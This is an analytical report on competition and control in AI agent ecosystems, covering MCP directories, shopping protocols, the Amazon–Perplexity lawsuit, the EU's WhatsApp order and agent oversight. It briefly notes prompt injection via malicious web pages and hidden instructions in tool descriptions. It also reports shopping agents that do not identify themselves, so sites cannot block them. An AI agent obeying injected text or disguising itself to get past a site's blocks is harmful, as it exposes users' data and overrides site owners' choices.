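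A2A might also help Ines if other companies' agents use hers. Google's *Building agents with the ADK and the new Interactions API* explains that outside agents can contact a Google-hosted agent through A2A without information about who hosts it. If Ines's agent worked this way, she could change hosts without asking other companies to rewrite anything, though she would still have to rebuild the agent.

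Suppose a cheaper model would save a developer €300 a month, and a day of her work costs €500. If switching takes three days with an agent loop she wrote herself, she recovers the cost in five months. If it takes fifteen days with a hosted loop, she needs 25 months, and by then there will probably be a different model she would rather use.

### Where delay helps the provider's own tools

Once the loop runs in OpenAI's data centre, OpenAI's web search and file search can run close to it, while requests to an outside MCP server have to cross the internet. Suppose a built-in tool responds in 0.05 seconds and an outside one in 0.3. Over 40 consecutive calls, the agent waits 2 seconds for the built-in tool and 12 for the outside one. The extra ten seconds would matter to a customer in a live chat, but not in an overnight job. The difference may also look small next to the time the model itself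 takes.

Where speed matters, a developer may choose OpenAI's file search over an independent one that finds better documents. That choice makes it harder to leave OpenAI, because the developer has one more tool to replace.

The AI Disclosures Project proposed letting developers run their MCP servers in the provider's cloud, next to the agent. At the end of 2025 it complained that no major hosted service allowed this. OpenAI now does, and its *MCP connections* explains how a developer can install an MCP server in the agent's sandbox and have the agent start it there. This should remove most of the delay for a tool such as a file converter, though Ines's agent would still have to contact the shop's order database. But a local server won't work in a sandbox that OpenAI hosts if the developer has blocked or restricted the sandbox's network access, as careful developers might.

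### Who gets into the directories

A toolmaker also needs people to find the tool. OpenAI opened its directory to outside submissions in December 2025 (*Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). It now calls the entries plugins and shares the directory between ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. Anthropic has one connectors directory for all Claude products.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
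| Who reviews entries | OpenAI, by automated scan or by hand | Anthropic, by automated scan, with human testing for some |
| Which entries get attention | Those OpenAI selects; developers can't apply | Those people use most; any entry can appear as a suggestion in a chat |
| When the company may remove one | At any time, for any reason, without notice | At any time, for any reason |
| How to object | Reply to the decision email | Email the review team |

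Many of the rules protect users. Both companies require accurate tool descriptions and forbid hidden instructions to the model. They also ban descriptions that steer the model away from competing tools. Otherwise the developer of an invoicing tool could tell the model to ignore every other invoicing tool.

Some of OpenAI's rules could also protect OpenAI from competition. Under its guidelines, a plugin should offer something that ChatGPT and Codex do not already offer. If OpenAI builds a popular plugin's main feature into ChatGPT, the plugin may no longer qualify. A directory can reasonably exclude useless duplicates, but this rule would also let OpenAI remove a plugin that does the same job better than its own feature.

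OpenAI also refuses plugins that mainly serve as unofficial connectors to another company's service. Anthropic requires a connector to use its developer's own interfaces or ones the developer may legitimately pass on. Both rules reduce the risk that an unknown intermediary will read a user's mail. They also help a company keep AI agents off its service, because it can decline to build a connector and count on the directories to exclude any built without its permission.

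Anthropic bans directory software from reading Claude's memory, chat history or a user's uploaded files. A malicious tool could do a lot of harm with that data. But the rule has no exception for a user who wants a memory service to copy her own history to another assistant, which is roughly what Moure and colleagues want. A narrower rule could allow such copying by services the user names, after some independent check.

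Anthropic makes firmer promises of neutrality. It says that inclusion in its directory is free and always will be, that no connector gets a faster review and that the directory is "a level playing field". But it allows rare exceptions to its terms for strategic partners. Some functions also require a "Verified" label, which developers cannot request. For example, only a Verified connector can use a different web address for each customer, as business software often does. OpenAI reserves the same function for "trusted developers" with whom it has an established relationship. A new company that needs this function may have to wait for a decision it cannot request.

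Neither company lets developers appeal to anyone outside the company or sets a deadline for its decisions. By comparison, the EU's Android order requires Google to answer rival assistants' applications for certification within four weeks. In *App rejected after a month with no explanation*, a developer asked on OpenAI's forum where to find the reasons for a rejection and was told to reply to the rejection email. This may have been a lapse, because OpenAI promises feedback on which checks a plugin failed in its *Remote MCP server review requirements*. Many rejections probably have mundane causes. Anthropic's *What is MCP?* attributes 30% of rejections from its directory to tools that lack the labels telling Claude whether they only read data or can change it.

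Toolmakers can also, in principle, reach users without the directories. A Claude user can add an MCP server by entering its web address, and Anthropic runs these custom connectors on the same infrastructure as listed ones. News publishers had no such alternative when they needed a place in Google's Top Stories. But most people will not look for a server's address, and Claude suggests listed connectors to them while they chat. A toolmaker that loses its listing can keep its existing users but will struggle to attract new ones.

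### How concentrated MCP use is

If a handful of servers received most of the traffic, their owners could have a lot of power over agents. Rosenblat and colleagues' *MCP in Practice*, republished by O'Reilly (2025), looked for such concentration among 2,874 MCP servers from one list. It counted each server's stars on GitHub, where developers share code. The top ten had 45.7% of the stars, and the top tenth, about 287 servers, had 88.3%. Browser Use, which lets an agent operate websites as a person would, had about 61,000 stars.

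GitHub stars don't reliably measure use, because people can star a project they admire but never install, and a company whose agents call a server a million times a day may not star it. Stars also apply to a whole project, so a popular program that adds MCP support keeps the stars it already had. Servers without a public GitHub page have no stars, so the count leaves out services that companies run privately. The study also did not examine clients, the part of the market where ChatGPT and Claude compete.

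Popularity also gives a server's owner less power if users can run the server themselves. Only three of the ten servers (GitHub, Framelink and Context7) depended on a single online service with no local substitute. The owners of the other seven could stop updating them, but would find it harder to cut users off.

*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) collected 17,630 listings from six marketplaces over 14 days to check how many were real projects. Removing empty placeholders, inactive copies and projects with no working code left 8,401 valid projects, of which 8,060 were servers and 341 were clients. More than a fifth of the servers had been inactive for over a year. The totals that marketplaces advertise are therefore a poor measure of how much choice an agent's developer has.

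In the same study, however, only 6.9% of projects appeared in four or more marketplaces and no marketplace had a complete list, so no single one controlled what developers could find in 2025. The assistants' own directories have since become another place to find projects, and ordinary users are much more likely to see them than to see the marketplaces.

Stars would matter less if there were good figures on use, but no public count for 2026 seems to show how tool calls are divided among servers. Anthropic has much of this data, since it ranks its directory by use and its records of tool calls include what Claude sent and what the server returned. It shows developers the figures for their own connectors. It could also use the totals to see which tools are worth building into Claude, an advantage no independent toolmaker has. Rosenblat and colleagues suggest that developers of the most popular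 servers publish usage figures and how often they refuse or limit requests. Requiring the same of the companies that run the directories would be at least as useful.

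## Competing open protocols for shopping by AI agents

Most agents reach their tools through MCP, but shopping agents can use protocols from rival sponsors. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in September 2025. Google followed in January 2026 with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which works with its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). Several large retailers support both ACP and UCP, but some of the biggest sellers do not let outside agents buy from them.

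### What an agent needs to buy something

Suppose Tomas asks his AI assistant to send his sister flowers for about $35. The assistant needs a current catalogue, or it may choose a bouquet that sold out yesterday. It also needs a basket where the shop can enter the correct price, tax and delivery charge. Tomas's bank will want proof that he allowed the purchase, and the shop has to get paid, preferably without the assistant holding his card number. If the wrong flowers arrive, someone will have to look up what he agreed to.

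Online shops already do all this for human customers, but they normally assume that whoever typed in the card details and pressed "Pay" wanted the goods. When software presses the button, the shop can't tell whether the customer asked for these flowers, something else or nothing.

### Who runs the three protocols

ACP and UCP cover most of the same steps, from product data to delivery. AP2 covers only permission and payment and, according to its website, is available as an extension of UCP and A2A. ACP, UCP and A2A all use the Apache licence.

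OpenAI and Stripe govern ACP together. The project's page on GitHub describes handing ACP to a neutral foundation as a "future path". OpenAI and Stripe had not done so by July 2026, according to the software vendor Anglera, and still labelled the protocol a beta. Another vendor's guide, xpay's *ACP*, lists Meta as a third founding maintainer.

UCP has a broader group behind it. Google developed it with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. According to *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined its Tech Council in April 2026, and the council now has ten of a possible sixteen members. Stripe therefore has a say in both protocols.

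Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for logging in without passwords. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair its payments group, which is starting from contributions by Google and Mastercard. PaymentsJournal's *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* observes that the donation also helps keep Google deeply embedded in the field. Google made the main design decisions for AP2 before donating it, as it did with Kubernetes.

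| | ACP | UCP | AP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sponsors | OpenAI and Stripe | Google, with five retail companies | Google |
| Who decides | The founding maintainers | A council of ten companies | A FIDO working group |
| Use in late 2026 | Product listings in ChatGPT | Checkout in Google's products, for shops Google selects | Optional extension of UCP and A2A |

### Buying the bouquet through Google

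Google's assistant, Gemini, first chooses which bouquets to show Tomas. It can draw on the product lists that shops upload to Google's Merchant Center.

Google demonstrated UCP with a fictional flower shop. The shop publishes a profile at a fixed address on its website, listing the payment services it accepts and functions such as discounts. Gemini's request includes a link to a similar profile of its own. The shop's server compares the two and keeps only the functions both support. The link also identifies the company behind the agent, so the shop could serve one company's agent and refuse another's.

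Gemini puts a $35 bouquet in the basket. In Google's demonstration, which Rijo describes, the shop applies a 10% discount code and returns a total of $31.50. Tomas approves, and the shop charges him through Google Pay or another payment service it accepts.

If both sides support AP2, Tomas also signs two digital documents called mandates. According to the podcast site No Hacks, the Checkout Mandate authorises the basket and goes to the shop, while the Payment Mandate authorises the payment and goes to the card network and the other companies that process it. A mandate can be closed, which means it applies to one finished order, or open, which means it sets limits for a purchase the agent will make later. Google's example of a later purchase is an agent buying limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale, with no human present.

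### Buying it through ChatGPT

In late 2025, Tomas could have bought the bouquet inside ChatGPT through Instant Checkout, a feature that used ACP. The protocol was open to everyone, but OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* limited Instant Checkout to partners that OpenAI had approved. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported that the feature at first handled only single-item purchases in the United States.

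According to the Agentic Commerce Protocol's summary for developers, ChatGPT sends the shopper's basket to the shop's server, which returns the items, delivery options and total. When the shopper presses "Buy", ChatGPT sends the shop a payment token, a substitute for the shopper's card details. The shop charges the token through its own payment provider, creates the order and returns a link to it.

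Under either protocol, the shop remains the merchant of record, the business that legally makes the sale. It sets the price, ships the flowers and handles returns. But Tomas may never visit its website, and only the assistant's maker has a record of the conversation in which he explained what his sister likes.

### Ranking, fees and fraud

Google ranks products in Gemini, and OpenAI ranks them in ChatGPT. The protocols don't set these rankings, but adopting one can affect a shop's position. OpenAI promised in 2025 that neither its fee nor whether a product offered Instant Checkout would affect how products ranked. But when several shops sold the same item, Instant Checkout was a "considered factor" in the order of the shops, as the marketing agency PMG (2025) noted. Google imposed a much stricter condition on publishers when it allowed only AMP pages into Top Stories.

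OpenAI also charged the shop a fee for each completed purchase. If a florist made a 10% profit on Tomas's $31.50 order, or $3.15, a hypothetical 2% fee would take 63 cents, a fifth of that profit. The fee was for using Instant Checkout, and ACP itself was free for anyone to use. An essay on the AAIF's website argues that the shared protocol layer for agent shopping "should not become another toll road". Free licences prevent fees for using the protocol, but an assistant's maker can still charge shops for reaching its users. Google can earn money from shops without a fee on each sale, because it already sells them advertising.

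The card networks' existing rules mostly determine who bears fraud losses. An online shop usually bears the cost of a fraudulent card payment unless the card issuer confirmed the buyer's identity, for example through the bank's app. A signed mandate gives the shop better evidence that Tomas approved the order, but it would protect the shop from losses only if card networks and issuers accepted it for that purpose.

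A mandate also does not settle whether the agent chose well. Suppose Tomas signs an open mandate for flowers costing up to $40, and the agent sends his sister a $38 funeral wreath. The purchase is within the limit and involves no theft. As Wagman (2026) writes in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." The shop may have done nothing wrong, so Tomas would have to complain to the agent's maker, which was not the seller.

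### OpenAI's retreat and the return to ordinary websites

On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would let merchants use their own checkouts while it focused on helping people find products. OpenAI said in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that Instant Checkout was less flexible than it had wanted. It kept ACP and extended it to carry product lists and promotions from shops to ChatGPT.

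In November OpenAI returned to payments with ChatGPT Wallet, which works without the shop adopting any shopping protocol. In a post on a Korean programmers' forum, *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시*, Park (2026) notes that neither the announcement nor OpenAI's guide for businesses mentions ACP. The Wallet works with OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, which have their own browsers. A dot goes to the florist's ordinary website and fills the basket as a person would. Tomas then reviews the shop, items, total, card and delivery details on his phone and approves with his face or fingerprint. If anything important changes before payment, he has to approve again. The card network issues a token with its own card number, which the dot enters on the shop's payment page.

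The shop handles refunds and cancellations, and the card issuer handles disputes. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that OpenAI takes no cut "for now". The Wallet is still a small trial, open only to US subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan.

Retailers don't have to build anything new, but they may have to change how they block bots. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* that many retailers use software that blocks automated purchases, and that they now have to tell wanted bots from unwanted ones. OpenAI asks them to recognise Web Bot Auth, a method bots use to sign their requests.

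If agents become good at using ordinary websites, control over ACP or UCP will matter less. But OpenAI will still choose which florist Tomas sees first, and it has been expanding that part of its business. Three days before launching the Wallet, it introduced a hub where verified companies can manage their profiles in ChatGPT, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026).

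### Whether the rivalry helps merchants

Merchants got better terms from OpenAI within six months. OpenAI initially charged a fee on each sale and used its own checkout, Instant Checkout. Google then launched UCP with backing from Walmart, Target and Shopify, and about ten weeks later OpenAI let merchants use their own checkouts. Walmart and Shopify both seemed to be rethinking how they would work with ChatGPT around that time, according to Digital Commerce 360. UCP may have strengthened their position, but they could have held back from Instant Checkout without it, so the timing does not prove that UCP caused OpenAI's change.

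Merchants show little sign of splitting into camps. OpenAI names seven large retailers that supply product data through ACP. Four of them (Target, Wayfair, Best Buy and The Home Depot) also helped develop UCP or endorsed it. Endorsing a protocol takes much less effort than using it, but Target and Walmart had UCP checkout working in Gemini on the day it launched. Walmart also has an app inside ChatGPT, with its own loyalty scheme and payments. The protocols' sponsors cooperate too. Members from OpenAI, Google and the pharmacy chain CVS Health chair the FIDO group working out how people can safely delegate actions to agents.

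Supporting two protocols is a small expense for Target. A florist with one part-time web developer is more likely to depend on a platform such as Shopify, which helped design UCP and puts its merchants' products into ChatGPT without any work by them. The florist then doesn't have to choose between Google and OpenAI, but she may find it harder to leave Shopify.

PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one protocol to win, because probably none will. New protocols are still appearing. クラウド Watch's *乱立するエージェント標準の本命になれるか* (October 2026) reports on the Personal Agent Protocol, led by Meta and the customer service company Sierra.

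Competition between protocols helps merchants less with access and ranking. Google offers its checkout only to merchants it has selected, so a florist can publish a flawless UCP profile and still not get it. Selected merchants in the United States can choose among several UCP features in Merchant Center, but those in Canada and Australia have to wait until 2027 (Rijo, 2026, *Canada and Australia face 2027 wait for Google's Merchant Center UCP hub*). A shop also can't fix a poor position in ChatGPT's results by adopting UCP, because OpenAI still ranks what ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users see.

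Use of UCP also seems modest. According to Rijo's September 2026 explainer, only 26 sites have adopted it, about the same as the number of companies that backed it at launch. This suggests that most shops have not yet felt much pressure to join, though the number of sites is a poor guide to sales because one of them could be a national chain.

### Sellers that turn agents away

United Airlines announced in November 2026 that it would block agents from booking tickets. Amazon does not let outside agents buy on its platform, and it has sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent. Yet Amazon sits on UCP's Tech Council, which gives it a say in the protocol without obliging it to accept orders from Gemini.

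These companies may have good reasons for caution. OpenAI itself warns that fraud systems can mistake an agent's legitimate purchase for theft and cancel it, which is worse for a flight booking than for a flower order. But they are also in a position to refuse, because many customers go straight to their websites. Walmart, which sells less online than Amazon, has more to gain from shoppers who start in Gemini or ChatGPT. Google acted on similar incentives in chat when it joined the XMPP federation as a newcomer and left once it had a large network of its own.

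## Amazon and Meta's attempts to keep out other firms' AI

In October 2025 Meta announced that it would bar rival AI assistants from WhatsApp's business interface. Weeks later, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity to keep its shopping agent out of Amazon's store. Open protocols such as MCP and A2A could not have prevented either refusal, because they leave each company free to decide whom it serves. Since then, a US appeals court has limited Amazon's use of computer-misuse law, and the European Commission has ordered Meta to let the assistants back in.

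### Agents that work without the owner's cooperation

Refusals like these might matter less as agents improve. In *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, Marro and Torr (2026) argue that agents make interoperability much cheaper and "effectively unavoidable". They predict that any two digital services will be able to exchange data through an AI adapter, even if their owners object.

Part of the argument is that language models lower the cost of connecting programs. Say a charity keeps its donors' names in one program and wants to send them letters from another. The same field is named `surname` in one and `last_name` in the other, and the date formats differ. A programmer used to write the conversion code by hand and fix it whenever either program changed. A language model can read both formats, match the fields and write the code.

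Some owners would refuse to let other firms' agents connect to their programs even if connecting were free. If a program has no interface for other software, an agent can still open it in a browser and read, click and type as a person would. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, agents' success rate rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, close to the human rate of 78.24%. But WebArena's websites don't try to keep agents out, so these scores are weak evidence of how agents would perform on websites that do.

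Easy translation between protocols would help most against control of the specification. Marro and Torr want agent software to include adapters that convert between MCP, A2A and any later protocol. Developers could then leave a captured protocol more easily, and a fork would need less support from existing servers.

Marro and Torr concede many risks but consider them solvable. A malicious web page can trick an agent into revealing passwords. An agent can match the wrong fields and corrupt data without anyone noticing, and a small change to a page can break a working connection. Website owners may also fight back, as the internet company Cloudflare does with a tool that sends suspected AI crawlers through pages of nonsense. Lock-in may return at the level of the agents if the makers of popular ones favour services that pay them.

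They also think agents should respect the prices, rate limits and contracts that apply to human developers. A company whose terms forbid agents could then keep out every agent that followed this advice. Interoperability is unavoidable only if some agent makers ignore a platform owner's wishes, as Perplexity did.

### How Comet shops on Amazon

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user who is logged in to Amazon asks it to find printer ink, the Assistant takes a screenshot of the browser and sends it to Perplexity's servers. A model there works out the next step, such as typing "ink cartridge" into the search box, and the servers send the instruction back to the browser, which carries it out. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), only the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicates with Amazon.

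This looks to Amazon like Priya doing her own shopping. Browsers normally send websites a short label, the user-agent string, that names the software. Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products could not use the store. Perplexity still declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. It accused Perplexity of disguising its Comet browser as a human user to get past technical barriers. It also complained of privacy risks, a worse shopping experience and the work of filtering out AI traffic before charging advertisers (eMarketer, *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*, 2026). Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" people with ads (Atkins,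 *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, 2026). Both companies could be right about the advertising, since shoppers don't see the ads on pages that an agent reads for them.

### The injunction and the appeal

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws, according to Mondaq (2026). Comet's users had agreed to the access, but Amazon had not. Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, an earlier case in which a company sent messages through Facebook without Facebook's permission. She barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems and ordered it to destroy the data the agents had collected. She gave the company a week to ask for relief from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)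 reported that the appeals court paused the injunction before it took effect.

As the judges looked for an analogy at the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to Stockopedia. One could equally say that the user goes in herself while Perplexity gives her directions.

The court's decision of 4 August was closer to the second description. To win, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without permission, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the claim failed on the access requirement. The judges took "access" to mean entering a computer system, and held that only a person can do this under the law, whereas the Assistant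 was "a tool, not a person". Only the user's computer communicated with Amazon, so it was the user who had entered. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the company's own systems had caused the messages to be sent.

The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. Amazon's interpretation could have made people criminals merely for using an AI browser. The California claim was likely to fail for the same reason as the federal one.

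Amazon had little evidence of serious harm either. It argued that the Assistant might not pick the best product or price, but the judges considered this argument weak and abstract. They were also unconvinced by its security concerns. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

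### What the judges left open

The appeals court decided only whether Amazon was likely to win, based on the evidence so far. Its judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". A case involving an agent with more autonomy, or one whose maker's servers contact a website directly, could have a different result.

Many agents use a browser on their maker's servers, which lets them work while the customer's computer is off. If Priya bought the same ink through one of these agents, the agent's maker might be the one accessing Amazon. The legal result would then depend on where the browser runs, which hardly matters to Priya or Amazon. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, expects this kind of test to produce inconsistent rulings and high legal costs (comments on McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

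The case went back to the lower court, where Amazon can pursue other claims. The appeals judges noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Those terms could matter as much as LinkedIn's did in an earlier dispute. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that hiQ, a data company, had not broken the hacking law by copying public LinkedIn profiles. But the lower court then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction, according to Ropes & Gray.

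Amazon first asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its August ruling. It argued that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents", according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026). The court refused on 10 September. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court with a statement contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. The accusation could affect the case as well as Perplexity's reputation, because the August ruling depended on the judges' understanding of how Comet worked.

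Contract claims can also affect customers. Priya agreed to Amazon's terms when she opened her account, so she may be breaking them when she sends an agent to shop. Suing her over printer ink would embarrass Amazon, but a warning that she could lose her account might be enough to stop her, because that would be a serious threat to a regular customer.

### Blocking an agent without a court

Amazon can block software without a judge's permission. The August ruling did not require it to serve the Assistant, and it can still look for signs of a bot, limit how quickly an account makes requests, or demand proof that a person is present.

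Amazon used this freedom against Muse, a personal AI agent that Meta launched in September 2026. Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from the product. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a pop-up saying that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to capture customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse could use stored passwords without seeing them. Amazon's spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits an app that lists a restaurant as a partner better than it fits an assistant that places an order exactly as its owner would.

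The block is recent, and Meta may find a way around it, but it is already evidence against Marro and Torr's claim that websites made for people can't effectively keep machines out. An agent may be able to press every button on a page and still not pass for a person. Meta also has other business with Amazon to protect, so it may hesitate to disguise its agent in ways a start-up would. Blocking can also discourage firms from having their agents identify themselves, because agents that do are the easiest to block.

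### Meta's ban on rival assistants in WhatsApp

Meta wanted Muse to shop at Amazon, but it had already shut other companies' assistants out of WhatsApp. Businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp through the WhatsApp for Business API, which lets a travel agency, for example, answer customers in a chat. AI companies used it too, so until January 2026 people could message ChatGPT, Perplexity or smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke in WhatsApp. The Digital Markets Act's duty to connect chat services did not protect this access, because that duty concerns messages between people.

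| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 October 2025 | Meta announces a ban on other companies' general-purpose assistants |
| December 2025 | The Commission opens an investigation, and Italy's competition authority imposes interim measures |
| 15 January 2026 | The ban takes effect |
| 9 February 2026 | The Commission sends Meta its objections |
| 4 March 2026 | Meta readmits the assistants for a fee |
| April 2026 | The Commission objects to the fee |
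| May 2026 | Meta offers one month of free access |
| 9 June 2026 | The Commission orders Meta to restore the old terms |

The complaints came from the developer of Poke, the French start-up Agentik and a Spanish rival, according to GDN Online. The European Commission's *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures* (2026) explains that the Commission left Italy out of its February objections because Italy had acted before the ban began. When the Commission issued its June order, it was only the third authority to act, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law* (2026).

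Better agents would not have solved this problem for Luzia, because an agent that imitates a customer can get into a shop but doesn't bring its maker new users. The business interface let Luzia reach people who already had WhatsApp and did not want to install another app. Luzia's assistant might be able to operate WhatsApp on a customer's screen, but only after that person had installed the assistant.

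### The test for interim measures

EU competition cases can take many years, so the law lets the Commission impose temporary orders while it is still investigating. Under Article 8(1) of Regulation 1/2003, the Commission must find an infringement "at first sight" and show that action is urgent because competition could suffer serious and irreparable harm.

The European Commission found that Meta had probably dominated the market for consumer chat apps in the European Economic Area since at least January 2023. Meta's apparent abuse was refusing to let others use something it had built for outside businesses and had previously opened to them, according to the Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). The Commission considered the case urgent because small companies could still challenge large ones in the market for AI assistants but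 might lose that chance before the investigation ended.

The Commission thought the March fee had much the same effect as the ban. Its competition chief, Teresa Ribera, called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026), but gave no figure. Even a small charge can be expensive for a chat assistant, which sends far more messages than a travel agency. At a hypothetical 5 cents a reply, the assistant's maker would pay €30 a month for a person who gets 20 replies a day, which is more than many people would pay for the service.

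The order gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, including free access. Those terms must stay in place until the Commission reaches a final decision, or until June 2029 at the latest. If Meta disobeys, it risks daily penalties and a fine of up to 10% of its yearly turnover.

The Commission had used this power only once before under the current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. Houthoff's *A rare show of force* (2026) describes it as powerful but historically underused. The Commission issued the order less than eight months after Meta announced the ban, whereas Sun waited more than five years for the first decision about Windows servers. Marro and Torr expect agents to help users while slow regulators catch up, but the Commission acted fairly quickly in this case.

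The remedy for Meta was also easy to write, because Meta only had to resume something it had done until January, whereas the Android decision requires Google to build new features by August 2027.

### Meta's objections

Meta said it would appeal. It complained that the Commission had let "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free, at the expense of European businesses that pay for it (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). As with the Android decision, an appeal would not by itself suspend the order.

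The complaint about OpenAI is partly fair, because ChatGPT doesn't need free access to WhatsApp to survive. But an order covering only small companies would have required the Commission to decide which companies counted as small, and the earlier free terms had applied to everyone.

Meta also argued that other firms' assistants didn't need WhatsApp, that the technical burden justified keeping them out, and that its fee had restored real access. The Commission rejected all three arguments in the full text of its decision, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The first argument still has some force, because anyone can install ChatGPT as a separate app. It is weaker for an unknown start-up, which has to persuade people to try its assistant.

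Meta could still make a narrower argument about cost. Handling millions of extra messages does cost it money, and Marro and Torr accept that platforms may need to charge for AI traffic. The final decision could allow a fee based on those costs but prohibit one based on what Meta would gain from having no competitors, much as the Commission did with Microsoft.

### Permission to try and a duty to admit

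Perplexity has no remedy under the August ruling if Amazon changes its website so that Comet stops working, but Meta would risk a fine if it broke ChatGPT's connection to WhatsApp in Europe. Assistants on WhatsApp also have an official interface to build on, while Comet has to work from screenshots of pages that Amazon can rearrange at any time.

The American approach covers more cases because nobody has to show that a website is dominant. An agent built like Comet has the same defence against a hacking claim from a small florist as from Amazon. Losing the ability to threaten legal action may hurt the florist more than Amazon, because the florist probably can't afford good bot detection.

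Forcing a company to grant access is possible in fewer cases. The Commission needed evidence that Meta was dominant, and it relied on Meta having opened the interface before closing it. A company that has never admitted outside agents may therefore be harder to challenge than one that admitted them and later shut them out. If so, platforms have a reason not to open such interfaces, especially while they are unsure whether they will want to compete with the companies that use them.

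Neither decision sets up a way to check which agents deserve access. Amazon and Perplexity have nothing like the official vetting in UK open banking, so Amazon has to guess which visitors are agents, and Perplexity has a good reason not to identify its agents.

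## Who can watch and stop an agent that uses open protocols

Amazon has to guess which of its visitors are agents. A company whose own employees use agents can find out much more, because a task that runs over MCP and A2A passes through several organisations, each of which can keep records and refuse requests. The protocols allow this oversight but require little of it. In practice, the number of parties that can check an agent depends mostly on where it runs and what the employer has set up.

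### A contract that needs translating

Suppose Hana works for a construction firm that has bought an assistant from a start-up. The assistant runs on her laptop and uses another company's model. She asks it to get a supplier's contract translated into German. The assistant reads the file from an online document store through MCP, then sends the text to a translation company's agent through A2A. The contract contains prices the supplier wants to keep secret.

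| Party | What it can see and record | What it can refuse or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Hana's request, the contract text and the tool calls its model chose | Further requests to the model |
| Application maker | Whatever the assistant reports back to it, which could be everything | The assistant itself, by disabling the account |
| Employer | Whatever the assistant logs for it or sends through its gateway | Hana's access to the assistant, the store or the translator |
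| Document store | Which application asked for which file, and when | The file, before sending it |
| Hana | Whatever the assistant shows her | Any step the assistant asks her to approve |
| Regulator | Nothing during the task, but it may demand records later | Future use, if the law lets it issue an order |

The translation company also has the full text, and its agent can reject the task. Hana's firm sees only the task's status and result, so it can't tell whether that agent passed the contract to a subcontractor.

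Nobody in the table can undo the disclosure once the translation company has the prices. If the firm notices five minutes after the contract has left, it can still withdraw the assistant's access to the store and ask the translation agent to cancel. According to Ghumare, A2A also lets the firm list its unfinished tasks, so it can look for similar ones. The most useful checks happen before the text is sent, and the document store, the employer and, if the assistant asks her, Hana are best placed to make them.

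A2A also lets an agent pause a task when it needs a credential or a person's approval. The agent moves the task to a state called `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` and explains why. If the translation agent wanted a freelancer to check a difficult clause, it could ask first, and Hana's assistant could pass the question to her. Pausing does not authorise anything, and a credential obtained during the pause does not automatically cover later messages. However, the translation agent decides whether to pause, so a careless one may carry on without asking.

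### When the model provider runs the whole agent

If the firm uses an agent hosted by its model provider, the first two rows of the table describe the same company. That company keeps the session record and designs the screen where Hana approves things. It can also stop everything on her side at once, which would be an advantage in an emergency.

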